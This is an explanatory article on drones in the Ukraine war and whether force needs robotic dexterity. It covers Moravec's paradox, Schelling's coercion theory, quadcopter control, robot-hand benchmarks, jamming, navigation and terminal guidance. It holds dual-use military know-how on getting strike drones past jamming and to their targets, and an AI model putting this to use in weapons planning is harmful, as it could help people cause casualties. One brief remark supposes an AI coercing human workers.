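# Military drones and whether physical force needs dexterity

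## Drones, dexterity and coercion

A military drone, or uncrewed system, is an air, land or water vehicle with nobody aboard. A remote pilot or software steers it, or the two share control. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, armed forces used drones mostly for surveillance and occasionally to fire a missile at a single target. Small armed drones now cause most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine.

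These machines are clumsy by human standards. A typical attack drone cannot change its own battery. A soldier plugs the battery in, fits the munition, carries the drone to a launch site and replaces the motor if it burns out. The drone depends on human hands for nearly everything except flying, but it can kill just by flying. This leaves open how far such physical power can go before the lack of hands stops it, and how much human handwork it requires.

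### Moravec's paradox

Many people who think about artificial intelligence expect its physical power to lag well behind its reasoning. The expectation goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the same decade, and the idea is now called Moravec's paradox.

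Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, but perhaps less than a hundred thousand to improve abstract thought. People find the old skills effortless because their brains do them so well. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) roughly estimated the computing power involved. The human retina detects edges and movement in about a million patches of the visual field some ten times a second. A computer needs a few hundred instructions for each of these 10 million detections, so copying the retina alone takes more than a billion instructions a second. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gives about 100 trillion instructions a second, an extrapolation Moravec himself called risky. In arithmetic, by contrast, tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second, and with effort. This difference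 is why computers of the 1950s could do the work of thousands of clerks, while early machines with a camera and an arm took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks.

Moravec thought cheaper computing would close the gap, and guessed that broadly competent robots might arrive by 2010. Until then, construction, protection, repair, cleaning and transport would "remain in human hands". Later writers turned the paradox into a forecast about jobs. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) expected machines to take over software engineering, the abstract parts of scientific research and much of high-level management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Erdil judged how hard a skill would be to automate by whether it is both old and valuable for survival, since natural selection will have improved such skills the most. Applied to power instead of jobs,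 the forecast is reassuring, because it implies that a machine able to outplan a general staff would still be unable to use physical force against anyone.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will appear to show an inverse relation whether or not one exists. Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard example of a skill that was hard for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012 and people stopped citing it. Anyone reassured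 by the slow progress of robotics could be similarly surprised.

This is a good argument against treating the paradox as a law, but it does less to counter the evidence on robot hands, whose record is long and rather poor. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 post, Brooks counts more than 65 years of attempts to make robot arms and hands manipulate objects. The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper of the mid-1960s, which has two flat fingers that open and close. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks judges that none was strong and durable enough for real industrial work. He runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has an interest in doubting humanoid ones, but it is easy to check which grippers factories use.

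Moravec's original sentence was about perception and mobility, and did not mention hands. A drone that picks out a truck and flies into it is perceiving and moving, both of which Moravec said were hard to give a machine. Machines that can see and move have since become cheap, but progress in handling objects has not kept pace. A forecast that groups perception, mobility and dexterity together as "the physical world" will be wrong about weapons, because a weapon may need only the first two.

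### What counts as dexterity

According to *The Role of Touch* (Almeida, Laschi and colleagues, 2025), roboticists widely define dexterity as the ability to move an object from a given position and orientation to any other within the hand's reach. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) ties dexterous manipulation more closely to machines with several fingers, which control an object precisely through many points of contact. A looser definition is more useful for judging drones. In this sense, dexterity, or fine manipulation, is the skilled handling of objects through controlled contact, such as plugging in a connector or replacing a motor. A two-jawed gripper that could do either reliably would count as dexterous.

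*Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Xiang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) describes manipulation as physically interacting with objects and changing their state. Taken literally, this means a drone that blows up a truck has manipulated it, but the manipulation was not controlled, because the drone did not adjust its actions to what it sensed on contact. Xiang and colleagues stress that a robot can observe some things only where it touches the object, such as how the force spreads or whether the object has begun to slip. Their classic example is pushing a peg into a hole. The peg catches on the rim, the direction of the resisting force shows which way it is misaligned, and the robot corrects and tries again. Even a crude measurement of that direction is enough, but without one the robot has to guess.

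How much touch matters depends on the task. Almeida and colleagues trained a simulated human-like hand to turn a ball the size of a tennis ball to a chosen orientation. The hand could do this without a sense of touch, using data on the positions of the ball and fingertips. Adding force sensors to the fingertips lengthened its runs of consecutive successes by up to 26 percent and made learning about three times faster. But managing without touch is much easier with a smooth ball in a simulator than with a stiff connector in a cold trench, half hidden by the hand that holds it.

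Three other abilities often travel under the same heading of physical skill, and none of them is dexterity:

- Locomotion is moving one's own body or vehicle from place to place.
- Perception is working out what is where.
- Steering is choosing a path so that the vehicle arrives at a particular point.

An attack drone needs little dexterity because it touches its target only once, at the end of its flight, and has nothing to correct afterwards. A drone that drops a bomb needs even less, since it only has to open a latch and let the bomb fall. A robot cart can carry ammunition for kilometres without being able to pick up a round, as long as someone loads and unloads it.

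### The main kinds of drone

The weapon most associated with the war in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft that its pilot flies through an onboard camera, usually straight into the target. Euromaidan Press' *Inside Ukraine's secret FPV drone labs racing to stay ahead of Russia* traces it to July 2022, when Vladyslav Ovcharenko, a soldier of Ukraine's 93rd Brigade, fixed a munition to a racing drone bought online and flew it several kilometres through the door of a hut with Russian soldiers inside. Ordinary camera drones hover and mostly fly themselves, but FPV drones of that period did neither, and their pilots needed long training. In early 2024 one producer's basic model reached about 8 kilometres, and its record was 23 kilometres with a light load.

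FPV drones are now among the cheapest of the many types of military drone. The table below uses 2026 prices from Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* for FPV drones, interceptors and one-way attack drones. The other costs and most of the ranges are only order-of-magnitude figures, because models differ so much.

| Kind | Main task | Rough range | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | Flying into vehicles, shelters and soldiers | 10–20 km, sometimes more | $300–400 |
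| Heavy bomber (large reusable multirotor) | Dropping bombs and mines, delivering supplies | 10–20 km | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars |
| One-way attack drone | Striking cities, refineries and air bases | Hundreds of km to more than 1,500 km | Up to $50,000 for a Shahed, up to $400,000 for the dearest Ukrainian types |
| Interceptor | Destroying other drones in the air | Tens of km | About $2,500 for a Sting |
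| Ground robot (UGV) | Hauling supplies, evacuating wounded, carrying mines or a gun | A few km to tens of km | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars |
| Sea drone | Attacking ships and ports | Hundreds of km | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |

Russia uses large numbers of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it strikes. Ukraine developed the Sting to intercept it. One night in March 2026, a two-person Ukrainian crew used Stings to shoot down 23 Shaheds in a single engagement. An American Patriot missile can also shoot down a Shahed, but it costs more than $3 million.

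Prices in the table rise mainly with range and payload. Hardly any of the money pays for the ability to handle objects. Some ground robots have a simple arm, but the aircraft and boats generally don't.

### Brute force and coercion

Whether that matters depends on what force is for. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling separated taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Brute force takes it by overcoming the opponent's strength, whatever the opponent wants. Coercion makes the opponent give it up through the power to hurt, and it works best when the coercer holds most of the hurt in reserve. The victim has to know what the coercer wants and believe that complying will bring relief, because a person who expects to die either way has no reason to comply.

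The same weapon can be used for brute force or coercion. A drone strike on a supply truck is brute force if the aim is to keep that load of shells from the front, and coercion if the aim is to make other drivers refuse to use the road. Schelling adds that the distinction can depend on the level of command. A driver who turns back out of fear has been coerced, while the general waiting for the shells has lost a delivery without giving in to a threat.

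Schelling also wrote that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," a limit that bears directly on machines without hands. Coercion can make the victim do the physical work himself. A police officer who knocks a man out has to carry him to jail, but an officer who uses a "come-along" hold can make him walk there by hurting him until he moves.

Drones also disrupt bargaining that relies on threats. Drivers who contest a crossing threaten each other with damage, and Schelling remarked in passing that such a threat is useless against an unmanned vehicle. Similarly, a defender can shoot down a drone but can scare off only the people who sent it.

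*Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), written for military readers, describes two forms of coercion: deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, and compellence, which makes someone act or stop what they have already begun. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to visibly give in. Both can work by denial or by punishment.

Denial persuades the opponent that the plan will fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a parked car. A camera, an anti-theft device or a lack of valuables inside makes the theft unlikely to be worthwhile, so the thief looks for an easier target. Punishment persuades the opponent that the plan would be too painful even if it worked. Biddle's example is a sign outside a house that advertises a security system, which warns burglars of unpleasant consequences. A good alarm also makes the burglary more likely to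 fail, and real threats often combine denial and punishment. In war, using drones to hit every truck on a supply road is denial, while using them to hit power stations in winter, so that the population tires of the fighting, is punishment.

### Where hands might be needed

"Can force do without dexterity?" is really three questions, and they may well have different answers.

Schelling's list of what a country can do forcibly includes exterminating, disabling and denying access, all of which an exploding drone might manage. It also includes seizing, disarming and confining, and it is less clear how a drone would do these. Whether military force needs dexterity depends largely on how often each kind of act decides a war.

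**Does control of people and places need hands?** Biddle argues that an army strong enough to control the ground can ultimately remove a government, install another and manage what follows without the adversary's cooperation. Soldiers do much of this by hand. They search cellars, take rifles from prisoners and move people who refuse to move. A drone overhead might get some of the same results through fear, as the come-along hold does, by making people lay down their weapons and walk where they are told. It is unclear whether this would last, or whether it would work on people who hide or doubt the threat will be carried out.

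Military drones still depend on manual work, because people assemble, arm, launch and repair them. Drone makers interviewed by Euromaidan Press in 2024 said they could quickly train anyone able to handle a soldering iron, which suggests that the work takes ordinary manual skill. Robots might acquire that skill, or engineers might redesign the work to require less of it. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and the suction cups that lift them developed together, so that warehouses could move parcels quickly without anything like a human hand. People might also keep doing the work for pay, out of loyalty or under threat. The possibility of threats matters most to arguments about AI gaining power, because an AI that could coerce human workers would not need dexterity of its own.

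## Why flying into a target is easier for a machine than using a hand

Most FPV drones are quadcopters, aircraft with four propellers, each on its own electric motor. The propellers do not swivel and the aircraft has no flaps or rudder, so the flight computer can vary only the speeds of the four motors. It uses those four speeds to control six degrees of freedom, which are movement along three axes (up-down, left-right and forwards-backwards) and rotation about each axis.

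### How four motors control a flying body

When all four motors speed up together, the drone climbs. When the two on the left run faster than the two on the right, it rolls to the right. Two propellers spin clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel out. Speeding up one pair while slowing the other turns the nose left or right. The computer therefore directly controls the thrust and all three rotations, but to move the drone sideways, it has to tilt it so that some of the thrust points that way.

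Newton's second law describes the resulting motion:

*m* **a** = *T* **b** − *m* *g* **z** + **d**

Bold letters stand for quantities with a direction. On the left, *m* is the drone's mass and **a** is its acceleration. *T* is the combined thrust of the propellers, which grows roughly with the square of how fast they spin, and **b** is an arrow of length one pointing straight out of the top of the drone. *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and **z** is an arrow of length one pointing straight up. The last term, **d**, is the force of the air on the body, including drag and wind.

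The computer mainly controls the term *T* **b**. It changes *T* by adjusting the motors' speed and **b** by tilting the drone. If the drone tilts 45 degrees and raises its thrust to 1.41 times its weight, the upward part of the thrust still balances gravity, so the drone stays at the same height. The sideways part accelerates it at 9.8 metres per second squared. Without drag, it would reach 100 km/h in under three seconds.

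Flight software usually divides the job into three feedback loops, one inside another:

1. The position loop compares where the drone is with where it should be, and works out the thrust and tilt that would close the gap.
2. The tilt loop compares the drone's actual tilt with that figure and sets a rotation rate to correct it.
3. The rate loop compares the reading from the gyroscopes with the rate just set, and adjusts the motor speeds.

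The inner loops run faster than the outer ones, so the drone has nearly carried out one command by the time the next arrives. The pilot of a basic FPV drone does the work of the two outer loops by watching the video and moving the sticks, while the computer controls only the rotation rates, which is largely why these pilots need long training.

Feedback works well in flight because small control errors usually have small effects. A little too much thrust sends the drone slightly off course, the sensors detect the drift, and the next correction removes most of it, so the controller doesn't need exact values for drag or wind.

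Steering towards a visible object is relatively easy. Sailors have long used the rule that a ship approaching on a constant bearing will hit them. Guidance software can use the same rule to cause a collision, by tracking the object from one camera image to the next and correcting the drone's course to keep the bearing constant. It needs no information about the object's weight or material. The object also grows in the image as the drone approaches, so its position becomes easier to measure just as accuracy starts to matter. Picking out the right object among smoke, decoys and camouflage is a separate and much harder problem.

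### Racing against human champions

Autonomous racing is the best public measure of how well machines can fly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) traces its history from a 2016 contest in which the top speed was 0.6 metres per second, slower than walking pace. By 2019 the best autonomous racer had peaked at 9.2 metres per second, but human pilots were still faster on comparable tracks.

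The turning point was Swift, a system that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023. In 2022 it raced three champion pilots on an indoor track, won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, with peak speeds of around 22 metres per second. One neural network found the gates in the camera image. Another, trained by trial and error, set the total thrust and the rotation rates, the same commands a human pilot gives. But Swift had help from a stereo camera, and part of its software had learned from a motion-capture system that tracked the drone from outside.

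At a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, each drone had to rely on one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and do all its computing on board. The course ran through 11 square gates, each with an opening of 1.5 metres, in a hall 100 metres long and 30 wide. The drone from Bahnam's team at Delft University of Technology flew two laps in 16.56 seconds, at speeds of up to 100 km/h, and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The published results omit the champions' times in the heats they lost and the Delft drone's time in the final, so they show little about the winning margins. But the fastest human time in the listed heats was 19.71 seconds, about three seconds slower than the Delft drone's best.

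The controller was a tiny network with three layers of 64 neurons. It ran 500 times a second on the flight computer and sent commands straight to the motors, replacing the usual nested control loops. The team trained it entirely in simulation, randomly varying the drone's physical properties, many of them by 40 or 50 percent, so that the network could not depend on exact values. Lap times in the real hall closely matched the simulated ones, but crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not accurately model the vision system's errors. The most reliable version completed 38 of 43 flights.

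These races test flight control and little else. The drones carried a map of the gates, which were all identical, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), which describes the same competition. Nobody tried to jam the drones, shoot at them or hide from them. The Delft drone came only third in a race among four drones because it had no way to avoid collisions. *On Your Own* (2025), from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, lists racing safely around people and other drones as an open problem.

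### What changes when a machine touches something

A robot hand has far more to control than a quadcopter. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describes a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, not counting the arm. Contact is a harder problem than the number of joints, because force appears suddenly when a finger touches an object and can grow very quickly.

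Suppose a robot is pressing a hard plastic part against a metal one, and the robot and the parts together give way by one millimetre for every 100 newtons of force (round numbers for illustration). If the robot's hand is half a millimetre too far forward, it presses with 50 newtons more than intended, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, which may be enough to crack the part. A drone half a millimetre off course in open air experiences no comparable change in force.

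The object can also slip or bend. Each fingertip may be clear of the object, gripping it or sliding along it, so five fingertips have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. The object responds differently to the same push in each combination, and a small error can switch the hand from one to another. A soft cable also changes shape while the hand is holding it. The quadcopter's equation, by contrast, stays the same from take-off until impact.

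Using a hand takes a great deal of sensing. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table and takes about four times as long to light one. Even then, she can feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, which most robots cannot.

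Training data for robot hands are also scarce. The Delft team could generate as much simulated flying as it wanted, because a short set of equations describes flight well enough. Friction, slipping and bending are harder to simulate accurately, so developers often have a person steer a robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, then train a network to imitate the recordings. These recordings usually include little or no touch data.

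### A metre against half a millimetre

Flying into a target also allows more error than using a hand. Suppose an explosive would disable an unarmoured truck from a metre away, while a hand fitting a small plug into its socket on the drone's circuit board must position it to within half a millimetre. Real figures vary widely, but on these assumptions the drone can miss by 2,000 times as much as the hand. The hand must also turn the plug the right way and push hard enough to seat it without bending the pins.

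A small racing drone could fly through the Abu Dhabi gates roughly half a metre to either side of centre without touching the frame. The machine that beat three world champions therefore had a tolerance about a thousand times looser than the plug's, although it was moving much faster.

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, guessed from videos that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres. An error of that size would be at most 3 percent of what the drone is allowed in this example, but 20 to 60 times the error the plug allows.

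An explosive compensates for imprecise steering, because the blast can damage a target that the drone narrowly misses. Thick armour or an earth wall reduces how far the drone can miss and still be effective, sometimes to zero. Explosives also cannot help a machine fit a part or bandage a wound. The operation still depends on a person's steady fingers before the flight, to connect the battery and fit the charge.

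### Brooks' case against dexterous humanoids

Brooks argued in September 2025 that the humanoid robots then attracting billions of dollars would not learn to use their hands well. Figure and Tesla, two of the companies building them, planned to train them largely on video of people doing manual work. They hoped to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where networks trained on huge amounts of data had overtaken carefully programmed systems.

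According to Brooks, those successes depended both on data and on ways people had already found to record the signal and keep the parts that matter. Speech software first splits sound into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks have a built-in structure that detects the same pattern wherever it appears in the picture. Language models start from writing, a very old technology for storing speech. Touch has no such tradition. There is no standard way to record a sensation in the fingertips, send it elsewhere and play it back, and video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed.

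Brooks also doubted that robots were learning the right thing, because their networks mostly turn current sensor readings directly into the next movement. He suggested that people often follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it as they go. He expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

The match demonstration supports only part of this argument. It shows that touch makes handling faster and more reliable, but the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match. Perhaps a robot could also use other senses instead of touch.

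Holson, who works closely with Brooks, had also complained about missing touch data. In September 2025 he published 15 household challenges for humanoids and thought the most difficult might take a year or 18 months. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Its robot spread peanut butter and opened a lock with a key, although it had no force sensors. Holson attributes this to cameras close to the fingers, which can reveal force indirectly by recording how far a rubber fingertip squashes or a knife bends. He cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

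So touch is less essential than Brooks thought, at least for getting a task done once, but the robot is still unreliable. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts average reliability on Physical Intelligence's challenges at about 52 percent. The robot was about five times slower than a person at using the key. It also turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its developers had trained it on those locks. Holson warned that it might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock.

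The evidence on connectors, which matter most for building and maintaining drones, is more encouraging. Rivière and Denain cite one system that inserted four types of rigid connector with 100 percent success, though it took 27 seconds for each. They also report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed. These connectors hang on flexible cables, which are especially hard for robots to handle. If the claim is right, Brooks may have been too pessimistic about at least one factory job. The same robot still might not be able to repair a damaged drone, because a factory can present each battery pack in the same position and light, while a damaged drone may have bent or dirty parts anywhere.

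### Robot hands at the end of 2026

Robots have improved quickly since Brooks wrote. General-purpose language models can now control them, often by writing code that moves the joints or the hand. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this in November with a simulated humanoid that had 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks.

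The robot was far more reliable at walking to a goal than at loading a dishwasher or washing machine. Every model got it there in every navigation episode. GPT-6.2 Astra also took a part from a conveyor and fitted it onto a cart every time, so the test does not show that these systems always fail at tasks involving contact. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

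Tests on real robots show similarly mixed results. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial in which the robotics company XDOF gave two-armed robots 16 tasks and repeated each one 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent success, against 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, neither of which any AI system had managed before. Earlier systems had failed to unfold the shirt in 143 valid attempts.

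More time helps a model more in simulation than in the real world. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports results from RoboDojo, a demanding benchmark, with the model allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9 percent, because it could notice a mistake and try again. On real robots, safety and mechanical limits left less room for repeated attempts. The model picked things up from a table well, but it struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

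Language models are also slow. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a set of real robots, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 in computing. The Delft racing network had two thousandths of a second for each decision. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, and do better when they supervise a controller engineers have already trained. That arrangement resembles the nested loops of a quadcopter, with slow planning on the outside and fast correction within. Engineers have solved the fast inner loop for flight, but for hands they have good inner loops only for some tasks.

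Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a dedicated robot model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable model of this kind. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists some of the gains over the earlier model. The success rate rose from zero to 93 percent for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup, and from zero to 52 percent for brushing rubbish into a dustpan.

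In a test on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them in assembly order. DeepMind reported a 96 percent success rate but, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they took. Even at face value, that rate is low for a production line. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a run of 20 brackets would be free of errors only about 44 percent of the time. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that simpler warehouse robots already exceed 99 percent.

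Robot hands may well keep improving. Playground measured no improvement on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but over the next three months the leading system's odds in Playground's comparisons rose 21-fold. If that pace held for a year, the best system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, in about three minutes each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter of them. Playground sells robot evaluations, and three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but the range is wide enough that it would be risky to assume robot hands will stay this poor.

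### Do drones refute Moravec's paradox?

Racing drones see and move better than champion human pilots, and Moravec thought these abilities were very hard to give a machine.

The racing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because flying a quadcopter through gates at 100 km/h is hard for people. Most adults would crash within seconds. A machine beating humans at a difficult, recently invented sport fits the pattern of chess and checkers. Robots still struggle with jobs that people barely notice doing, such as putting laundry into a drum.

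Drones count more against Moravec's explanation, that older skills are harder to automate. Insects were flying by sight more than 300 million years ago, long before any animal had a hand like ours. Yet engineers automated controlled flight early and still haven't built machines with skilled fingers.

The physics of flight makes it easier for a machine than fine manipulation. Flight involves few controls, smooth forces and generous tolerances, and engineers can simulate it with little computation. Fine manipulation usually has none of these advantages. Rivière and Denain found a similar divide in February 2026. Autonomous robots were already delivering food and inspecting infrastructure commercially, but most handling and assembly work remained in the laboratory. Ground robots on rough terrain fall in between, because their wheels are always touching surfaces that may shift or give way.

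## How onboard software replaces the pilot, and where it still fails

Unlike a racing drone, which only has to fly through gates already on its map, a military drone may have to get through jamming, find a target worth attacking and hit it. Somebody then has to check the result. By late 2026, software had taken over parts of this job on many drones and nearly all of the flight on a few.

### The stages of a strike

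The table shows who usually did what in late 2026.

| Stage | FPV drone near the front | Long-range attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | A pilot steers by video | Software follows a route that people have planned |
| Search | Crews of reconnaissance drones, helped by software that flags objects in the video | Analysts before launch, though a few Russian drones search for themselves |
| Recognition | The pilot, sometimes with software | Analysts or a remote operator; software on a few Russian drones |
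| Choice of target | A person | A person, except on a few Russian drones |
| Final approach | The pilot, or software on drones with terminal guidance | Software or a remote operator |
| Damage assessment | People watching video from another drone | People using drone video, satellite images or footage posted online |

On a typical FPV mission, a reconnaissance crew finds the target and watches it while a pilot flies the attack drone towards it. The crew also has to see what happened, because the impact destroys the attack drone's camera. Software helps with recognition, and by March 2025 it could pick out targets in combat from about a kilometre away, up from 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar wrote that month for the Washington think tank CSIS.

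Long-range strikes depend more on planning. Bondar describes Ukrainian drones that follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. The operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, received a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission from analysts he did not know. In a strike on a target more than 1,250 km away, he still flew most of the final approach by hand.

Software can follow a long route well as long as it has an accurate position for the drone. Both sides jam satellite navigation, so the drone may have to fall back on inertial sensors, which track its position by adding up its accelerations. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. If the sensor is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the drone will be 1.8 km off after ten minutes.

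Software can correct this drift by comparing camera images of the ground with stored pictures. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation, traces the method to American Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s. The control unit that does this on Russia's Kh-101 missile weighs about 20 kg, but newer Russian drones can use a computer the size of a credit card. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, notes that the method suits high-flying aircraft. Low-flying FPV drones have no comparable stock of reference images.

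In October 2026 Ukrainian investigators found a magnetometer in a Geran, the Russian version of the Shahed. The sensor may let the drone navigate by the Earth's magnetic field. The investigators told Laichter (2026, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*) that they were still working out its purpose and whether Russia could deploy it widely. They usually need four to six months to develop a countermeasure, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three.

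Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, is quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calling this safeguard "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to the software. His objection is serious when software proposes targets faster than anyone can check them, but it applies less to an FPV pilot who has personally followed a truck on video.

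### Control links and how they fail

A pilot can do any of this only while connected to the drone. Most drones use radio, which an enemy can jam by drowning the signal in noise. Bondar describes portable Russian jammers that protect the area within 200–300 metres of a valuable object, and larger ones that disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers also frequently interfere with its own drones.

The curve of the Earth also blocks radio. Over flat ground, the greatest range in kilometres is roughly

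*d* = 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the pilot's antenna and the drone in metres. With the antenna 10 metres up, a drone at 100 metres could keep contact out to about 54 km, but a drone at 2 metres would lose it at about 19 km. Hills and buildings shorten the range further. The video therefore tends to disappear as the drone dives, just when the pilot needs it most.

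Bondar reports that the signal can also lag by two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

Relays can carry the signal further. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes how Russia used them to steer long-range drones over Kyiv through a mesh network, in which each radio can pass signals to several others. In footage that Russia released on 29 September, a Geran-5 hit a business centre while a second drone circled almost three kilometres above, relaying the signal and filming the strike. If one relay fails, the signal can take another path, but jamming near the target can still cut the last connection.

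Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine instead trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which avoids both jamming and the radio horizon. But the cable can snag or break, its length limits the drone's range, and its spool uses weight that could have gone to explosives or a larger battery.

Satellite links work far behind the front, but they usually depend on a network that belongs to someone else.

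### The Starshield speed limit

Ukraine relies on SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, and on its military version, Starshield. Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports that Ukrainian forces use Starlink mainly for communication. Drone pilots use Starshield to steer interceptors into jet-powered drones and to strike depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front.

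Russia was the first to lose such a link. In January 2026, it was fitting Starlink terminals to its drones in large numbers. DroneXL (2026) described a new limit that cut the connection when a terminal moved too fast, and on 1 February SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, judged that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines.

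Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's president, posted on 14 October that the Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones now worked only up to 160 km/h (The Insider, *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*, 2026). He said the change had come without warning and disrupted several missions. Some of Ukraine's most-used drones had been flying twice as fast, so a 100 km flight would take them 38 minutes instead of 19. An interceptor limited to 160 km/h would have little chance of catching a jet drone. Marszałkowski (2026), in *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX*, mentions unconfirmed reports of connections failing at only 60–70 km/h, which would affect many slower drones too.

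Ukraine reported on 24 October that the connection was back. But in November, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the limit had affected front-line units for several days. SpaceX told the news site Axios that it had made no change, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026). Two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limit was still in place.

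It was unclear who could lift the restriction. Musk said the use of Starshield was up to the US government. But a Ukrainian official told The Kyiv Independent (2026) that when Ukraine had asked to use Starlink for strikes inside Russia, the US administration indicated that SpaceX should decide. SpaceX blamed the November disruption on a technical issue. Zelenskyy did not believe this, but either way, the Ukrainian crews could not fix the problem themselves.

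### How much terminal guidance helps

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot finds the target on video and locks the software onto it, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) puts this final distance at 100 to 1,000 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the 300 metres around a portable jammer in about 11 seconds, so even brief autonomy can decide whether it hits its target.

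Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The estimate came from a study based not on a controlled trial but on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. Success was also loosely defined, because operators expected the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", which might mean hitting a tank somewhere other than its weak point.

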